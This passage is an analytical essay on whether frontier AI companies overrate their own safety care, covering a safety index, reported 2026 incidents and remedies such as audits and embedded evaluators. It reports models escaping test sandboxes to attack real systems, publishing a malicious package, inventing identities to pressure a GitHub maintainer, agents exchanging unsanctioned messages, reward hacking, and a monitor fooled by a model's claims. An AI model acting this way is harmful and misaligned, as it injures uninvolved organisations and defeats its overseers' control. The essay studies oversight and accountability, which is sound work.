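It is hard to say how much the grades depend on paperwork. Two of the six domains, safety frameworks and information sharing, mostly concern what a company publishes. Averaging the letter grades in the other four gives Anthropic 2.3, OpenAI 1.9 and Google DeepMind 1.8, so the order at the top doesn't depend on those two. However, the graders learned about practice in the other four mainly from documents too, including the companies' own reports on their models and survey answers from five of the nine companies. A company that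 did excellent work but published nothing would therefore get a bad grade. The institute acknowledges that it couldn't check the companies' claims, couldn't assess how well they protect their model weights, and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to observe.

Some indicators also measure a company's agreement with its graders, such as whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. xAI answered the earlier surveys but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The missed survey can't be the whole reason for the drop, since the graders also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

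Mistral, a French company that lets users download and modify its models, objected that the index doesn't suit its way of working, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some merit, because a company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But Z.ai also releases open models, and it answered the survey and scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

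Graders who worry about extinction may mark harshly. This would lower every company's grade but affect their order much less, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves. A more serious problem is that the graders considered no evidence from after June 3. Anthropic's models had broken into outside computer systems in January and April, but nobody at Anthropic knew this by June 3, so the graders couldn't know either.

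### Tests that were not sealed

AI companies test how well a model can hack by giving it a practice network to attack. To see everything it can do, they usually switch off the safeguards used in the customer version, so the test's safety depends on keeping the model inside the practice network. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had been getting out of these networks.

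OpenAI's case came to light first. It had been testing a large number of agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) in an environment it believed to be isolated. Between July 11 and 13, the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that agents supposed to be separate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

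OpenAI admitted in its report on the incident that one of its teams had noticed the unauthorised communication in late May, but that its significance was not passed up the company. The US congressman Casar (2026) pointed to this admission in a letter to Amodei. Like NASA's first burned O-rings, the messages had done no visible harm at that point. OpenAI later disclosed three more incidents, according to CBS News.

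Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a model reached the open internet and broke into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The tests came from Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and both companies had believed this.

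Anthropic considered the damage done by Claude Opus 4.7 the most serious. The model's fictional target shared a name with a real company, and in four runs it attacked the real company and got into a database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

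In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR.

| Incident | What the company believed | How the company found out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | The test was isolated | Hugging Face announced a breach | About a week after the attack, and seven or eight weeks after the first sign |
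| Anthropic's first three | The tests had no internet access | It searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to three months |
| Anthropic's fourth | The same | It collected transcripts for METR | About seven months |

Routine monitoring did not raise the alarm in time in any of these cases. Casar told Amodei that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the first three. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, mentions a similar incident with a third company's model, Meta's Muse Spark.

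Like NASA, Anthropic had been careful in some areas and lax in others. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, in which about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and the product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence in that area.

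### Blaming the misconfiguration

On July 30 Anthropic called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings). Anthropic meant that someone had left a connection open and the models had reasonably treated what they found as part of the exercise.

Within ten days of learning about OpenAI's accident, Anthropic also listed ways in which its own incidents differed. Anthropic had found them through its own review, before any victim complained. Its models had used an open path, whereas OpenAI's had exploited a flaw. Its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. These differences were all accurate as far as Anthropic knew, and they all favoured Anthropic. The list left out how long each company's incidents had gone unnoticed, a measure on which OpenAI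 did better.

Anthropic repeated the explanation in a letter to Congress in August, which Calvin quotes in a list that Mowshowitz reprints. It described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Casar complained that the company had not released the logs or said whether it could now affirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic announced a fourth incident a week later.

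By then it had changed its account. On August 31 it wrote that the incidents reflected poor operational security and also two faults in the models, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9 it withdrew the July explanation more fully. Its staff had rerun the models from various points in the original transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence in front of them. They found that:

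- Mythos 5 mostly carried on when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system.
- The research model, whose decision to stop had seemed encouraging in July, continued its attack in most of the reruns.

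Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. An outsider makes the same mistake by taking a founder's word that he is careful. So did a new automated monitor that Anthropic tried out on the Mythos 5 transcript, which treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true and found nothing wrong.

The July explanation was still partly right, because none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed, as Anthropic still believes. But the incidents also required models that would keep attacking despite signs that the target was real. When an accident has two necessary causes, a company can truthfully name either one, and it is tempted to name the one that causes it less trouble. A misconfiguration takes an afternoon to fix, whereas a flaw in a model's character is a flaw in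 the product the company sells, and nobody knows how to fix it reliably.

Anthropic later built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. Since the setting was the same, the difference must lie in the models. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their figure may overstate how often they would seriously harm a real company.

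Even in July Anthropic had evidence against its explanation. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and carried on in all four runs. Anthropic reported this openly but did not change its overall verdict. It may have been sincere. A company that has spent years training its models to behave well will find a technical fault more believable than a reckless model, much as Van den Steen's founder blames bad luck.

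Blaming the misconfiguration helps the model's reputation more than the company's, because the company is responsible for checking that a test is sealed. If the open connection had been the only cause, the incidents would still have been strong evidence of careless testing, though not of bad training. Careless testing should matter at least as much to an outsider judging how careful the company is.

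An explanation like Anthropic's deserves belief when the company has tested it against the alternative and would accept it from a competitor. The July explanation failed the first condition because Anthropic had not yet run the experiments. Anthropic later ran them and, within six weeks, published results that contradicted the explanation. It also released the most damaging transcript and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate. But Congress was asking questions and METR was about to see the records, so it is hard to know how much Anthropic would have disclosed without that pressure.

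### The British tests

In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, again without the usual safeguards.

The worst case was an attack on a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 failed at its assigned task, then submitted malicious code to the project and invented identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. The attack did not succeed. In further tests, the institute told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model often acknowledged that it might do harm and went ahead. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began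 the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

These figures are better evidence than the companies' own accounts because a third party designed the test and included models from two companies. If both models had the same opportunities and each action were independent of the rest, a split as uneven as 17 to 2 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the actions were surely not independent, because one decision to attack a project may lead to several unsanctioned actions, such as writing the code, inventing an identity and then inventing another. The replays are more convincing because they start every model from the same point, although Mythos 5 had already gone wrong by that point.

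OpenAI's advantage in the August results did not carry over to GPT-6 Astra, which the institute tested in a full simulation before release and reported on in September. According to The Next Web, Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute has no product to sell and its whole purpose is safety, yet a model it was responsible for attacked a stranger's project. This also suggests that commercial pressure alone doesn't explain such incidents.

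### An outside reading of a risk report

METR has examined whether a company has good grounds for its confidence when nothing has visibly gone wrong. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little chance of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material and let it publish its opinion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published two versions of the review in May, the second taking account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

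The reviewers' finding is close to a direct observation of overprecision. Anthropic had stated its conclusion more firmly than its published reasons allowed, and people who had seen some of its unpublished reasons thought so too. The reviewers were not saying that the risk was high.

METR has judged other parts of Anthropic's work more favourably. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that Opus 4.6 might undermine the company's work, METR found the evidence mostly clearly presented and suggested further analysis in places. In October, Mowshowitz summarised another METR review as questioning a risk report's method while affirming that the risk was low.

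Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers events only up to July 15, about a week before the company started the search that found the incidents. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

### Why the counts don't rank the companies

Anthropic now has four publicly known break-ins, a critical review from METR and the worse of the British institute's two results in August. Some companies lower in the index have no such record. That doesn't mean they are more careful, because an accident is counted only if the company or a victim looks for it, finds it and reports it.

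Suppose company A has had 10 incidents, finds 8 of them and publishes all 8. Company B has had 30, finds 6 and publishes 3. An outsider who goes by the published figures will think B is more than twice as safe as A, although it has had three times as many incidents. If B became more careful, it could look worse, because it would find more of its past incidents.

Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three to four because someone checked a different set of transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out, and found no other incidents as bad, so the count is now fairly well supported. Most clean records elsewhere are not well supported. METR (2026) announced at the end of August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking anyone, and promised a more detailed account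 later. Before July 23, Anthropic could also have said that it had no evidence of this.

Two companies with equally reckless models could have very different records, even per test, depending on which exercises they happened to run. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Mythos 5 misbehaved in most runs once Anthropic recreated the situation. The behaviour had seemed rare because the situation was rare. It required an exercise with no proper solution and mixed signals about whether it was real, and Anthropic admits that it had never tested for this before release.

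Testing the models directly avoids the problem of disclosure, but the rankings change with the benchmark. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another measures how often an attacker can take over a model by hiding instructions in what it reads. Google's newest models did best on this benchmark, with attackers succeeding about 2 per cent of the time. Google's ranking therefore depends on both the benchmark and the model chosen. Gray Swan says that it pays for the public tests itself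 and controls the findings. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest when OpenAI's model ranks first.

A model's conduct in a test doesn't directly show how careful its maker is. A careful company might build a dangerous model, notice the danger and withhold it, while a careless one might release a model too weak to do harm. Mythos 5 did so much damage partly because it was so capable, which is one reason its maker withheld it from the general public. The tests also ran without the safeguards that customers get. By Anthropic's own calculation, the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three incidents.

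A company's care in training has some effect on how its models turn out. Anthropic demonstrated this by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a better score, while normally trained models did nothing as bad.

This makes the state of a company's training exercises some of the best possible evidence of how careful it is, but outsiders can hardly ever see it. Anthropic reports that by the spring of 2026 it was producing exercises faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises it was using. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes approved exercises that its automatic checks had correctly flagged. The index's graders might have marked Anthropic down for this if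 they had known about it in June, but Anthropic didn't publish it until the end of August. A rival with the same fault could have kept its grade by not disclosing it.

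## What reduces overconfidence in one's own care

A founder who suspects that he overrates his own care can try to improve his judgement or let somebody else judge. In their review of biases in AI safety, Roy-Stang and Davies similarly distinguish remedies that people apply to their own thinking from remedies that an organisation builds into how it makes decisions. Psychologists have tested the personal remedies more often, mostly on students.

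### Correcting one's own judgement

Learning about a bias, the easiest remedy to try, may not stop people from thinking they are less prone to it than others. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several well-known thinking errors to students, 482 of them in the first of two studies, and asked how likely they and the average student were to make each one. Even with the descriptions in front of them, the students thought others were more prone to many of the errors. This bias blind spot was no smaller among the more intelligent students, and if anything slightly larger. Students who didn't show it were no better at avoiding the errors.

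West and colleagues compared students with one another without trying to train them, so their result doesn't prove that training is useless. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested computer games that let people practise avoiding several biases, including the blind spot, and told them how biased their answers were. The games reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately afterwards and at least 24 per cent two months later. But the researchers measured this with questionnaires, where people lose nothing by giving humble answers.

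Calibration training teaches people to match their confidence to their accuracy, so that they are right about nine times in ten when they say they are 90 per cent sure. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff put people through 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, with nearly all of the gain coming after the first round of feedback, but the skill carried over only modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training made volunteers' forecasts of world events 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. A developer could practise on questions whose answers he will soon learn, such as whether a test network will stay sealed this month, but he can't count on the skill carrying over to judging the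 risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Another remedy is to consider the opposite. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to read, one favouring each side. Both camps became surer of their original views, even when told to be as objective as possible. This did not happen when the researchers told readers to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. A founder whose model has passed a safety test can ask whether he would still call the test a good one if the model had failed. But trying to find too many objections can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that people who had to list ten ways a past event might have turned out differently became more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable, apparently because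 the list was so hard to complete.

In a premortem, a technique from Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues counted how many reasons people gave but didn't check whether the reasons were right, though people often cite it as proof that the technique makes them 30 per cent better at identifying the causes of failure. Klein and two colleagues later asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than a list of pros and cons did. Nobody knew how good the plan was, so the study can't show that the lower confidence was more accurate. A premortem might still have helped the car mechanics who didn't notice that the ignition system was missing from their diagram.

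### Forecasting from similar projects

All these exercises start from the founder's own plan. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested in 1979 that planners should instead start by asking how similar projects had turned out. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found evidence of the need for this when they asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and fewer than a third finished in the time they had predicted.

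Kahneman often described writing a school textbook with a team that expected to finish in about two years. A colleague then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. The British government leaves less to planners' discretion. Since 2004, its transport guidance has used the record of past projects to adjust cost estimates. Planners who will accept a 50 per cent chance of overspending on a railway add 40 per cent to the estimated cost, and those who will accept only a 20 per cent chance add 57 per cent.

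Suppose an AI company claims there is only a 1 per cent chance that one of its models will break out of a sealed hacking test in the next year. A forecast from similar projects would go like this:

1. Find similar cases. The obvious ones are organisations that ran hacking tests in 2026 and believed the models couldn't get out.
2. Count the failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and reportedly Meta had incidents, while METR's first scan of its own tests found none. That is three out of four.
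3. Allow for silence. An organisation that found nothing had little reason to announce it. If six more ran such tests safely, the rate falls to three in ten.
4. Adjust for what has changed. Say the company has since hired outsiders to attack its containment, and they failed to get out. If they would fail 95 per cent of the time against containment that is going to hold, and 30 per cent of the time against containment that isn't, the chance of a breakout falls from 30 per cent to about 12.

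The company would need four independent tests of that quality to bring the figure below 1 per cent. The method's weak point is the choice of cases. Anthropic could cite the failure rate across its test runs, about one in 23,500, which sounds much safer. But if runs failed independently at that rate, repeating the full set would have a more than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. A company can also object, perhaps rightly, that its new containment is nothing like the old. To use the method, it must at least state what is different and how much weight that evidence deserves.

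None of this helps much with restraint bias, for which Roy-Stang and Davies found no remedy. But people can arrange to rely less on their future self-control. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Smokers offered the account, whether or not they took it up, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who were not, and a surprise test at a year gave a similar result. The account made smoking expensive but did not correct smokers' opinions of their own willpower. Only 11 per cent of those offered the account signed up, and smokers who trust their willpower have the least reason to do so.

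### Answering to somebody else

Having to explain oneself to others can make people more careful, but often it just makes them say what the audience wants to hear. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and when their audience:

- has views they don't know
- cares about accuracy
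- cares about how they reached the judgement more than about the result
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

In an experiment by Tetlock and Jae Il Kim, people predicted how strangers had answered a personality questionnaire. Those told from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident, but those told only after studying the evidence showed little benefit. Accountability can also reduce self-flattery. When Constantine Sedikides and colleagues asked students to grade their own essays, those who expected to defend the grade to another person gave themselves lower grades.

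By the time a founder answers to investors and employees, he usually knows what they hope for and has long since announced that his company is the careful one. If Lerner and Tetlock are right, he will probably spend his effort defending that claim.

Developers can answer to others more formally through a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a safety case for the claim that a model lacked the ability to help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and 95 per cent confidence in all of them together required 99.3 per cent confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). At 90 per cent confidence in each, the total would fall to 48 per cent. This calculation is a useful correction for overprecision, since someone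 fairly sure of every step may not notice how quickly the doubts add up.

The calculation assumes that every component must hold and that errors in the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues note that several arguments for the same claim might do better. For example, if two independent arguments each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 4 per cent. But a company's blind spots can affect both arguments, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company try to find the flaws.

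If nobody seriously challenges a safety case, it may only document the existing belief that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

Finding a danger doesn't stop the work unless someone can refuse to go ahead, as an airline captain or the director of the Navy's reactors can. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. According to InfoQ, OpenAI has also built a central system called Control Room, which can halt a research model within 35 seconds of a manager's decision. However, only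 OpenAI's managers can order the halt. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the nonprofit above OpenAI kept full control over decisions such as when to resume training after an incident, and sees early signs that the nonprofit is not exercising enough oversight.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside a company with access to its models and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators. His reason, which Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, was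 that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

In October, Anthropic began giving six people from METR company computers, office space and access to much the same tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic has removed from its reports and whether it thinks the removal was justified. OpenAI began a similar arrangement with four organisations in November, on narrower terms.

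| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact a few set categories |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow reviews of biological safety | Needs Anthropic's permission to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Look for models that secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
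| Transluce | OpenAI | Review alignment tests for six weeks | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI embedded evaluators voluntarily, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for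 such work, that evaluators may ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Embedded evaluators could correct overplacement better than any personal remedy, because METR now works inside two rival companies and can compare them, which neither founder can do. The evaluators also meet several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, although a founder can guess roughly what METR worries about. But at both companies they can only report, so even if they discover that a founder is wrong about his own care and tell the public, he can still carry on.

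METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests what such access can achieve, although the 11-week study began before the embedding. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the access seems to have changed the evaluators' minds. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety rules.

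Yet Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster too. That is a good reason to keep them from the public, but a company would give the same reason for withholding findings that embarrassed it. METR's right to comment on redactions in its embedded work should help outsiders judge whether the reason is sincere.

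Evaluation teams also need enough people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that the examiner teams based in large banks, which Anthropic itself uses as a comparison, have far more staff and decades of practice. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Six people can still find serious problems, but they can't give much assurance about the areas they didn't examine.

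### Fourteen days

Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Safety and security research is exempt. He also called for a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

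Like the smokers' savings account, the rule is a remedy for restraint bias, because Anthropic decided on it before the next tempting model existed. But Anthropic can change or break its rule without a fixed penalty, unlike the smokers, who lost their money if they failed. Tech Trenches adds that the company decides which research counts as safety work, a distinction that is often hard to draw. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions also makes it a more useful research assistant.

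If the founders are wrong about their control, a 14-day wait before using a new model in capability research will help only if somebody finds the problem in that time and has the power to act on it. Anthropic took months to notice some of its own break-ins. At Anthropic's recent pace, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep a new model from helping with its successor at all. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly one every five or six weeks, so a 14-day wait covers about a third of the time until the next model is ready.

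### Audits by law and by promise

In the White House accord, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This could expose a company that overrates its own safety measures, but the accord is voluntary and any signatory can ignore it. It would therefore work on founders who are willing to find out that they are wrong, and they need it least. The accord may even have given OpenAI an easier promise to keep than Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November assessments as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention the pledge.

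Illinois's audit law works against restraint bias as well as overestimation, because a company can't opt out of a legal duty when a rival gets ahead. Congress could override it, as the draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have done to parts of state law. For any such law to be effective, auditors have to assess whether a company's rules are good enough as well as whether the company follows them. Checking compliance alone would not have prevented the Challenger disaster, since by Vaughan's account NASA mostly followed its rules.

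Who chooses and pays auditors also matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it is the best evidence available that independence changes what auditors report.

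### Objections and replies

By the Gujarat standard, the evaluators of AI companies are poorly protected from capture. The companies choose them, set the terms, and may not invite back an evaluator who makes trouble. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses part of this worry by insisting that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the organization's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which lets readers discount the findings if the limits are severe. Neither safeguard is as strong as assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund, which a law could require.

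Delays and inspections also cost money, and a company that bears them alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Amodei agrees, so he wants the rules to become law. His plan would also let the government halt the training or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks, so the decision to stop would no longer depend on the founder's opinion of himself. American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so he combines it with talks with China and export controls on chips. He also says that postponing its next training run helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, though he doesn't say how many were serious.

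The most detailed objection is that the rules would burden smaller competitors more. A $10 million audit would cost Anthropic about 0.015 per cent of its yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it would cost a start-up with $50 million in revenue 20 per cent. Amodei replies that he wants rules that fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, answers that the sample bill Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which he says is about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. He adds that the bill counted later training towards the total. A small firm that adapted someone else's open model might then have to pay for its own audits and embedded evaluators.

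If Sacks has described the bill correctly, this is a strong argument against its threshold but a weak one against audits. Lawmakers could raise the threshold to 10²⁶, which he says California and New York already use, or exempt companies that only adapt existing models. A higher threshold would burden fewer small firms, but it would rely more on the assumption that dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models.
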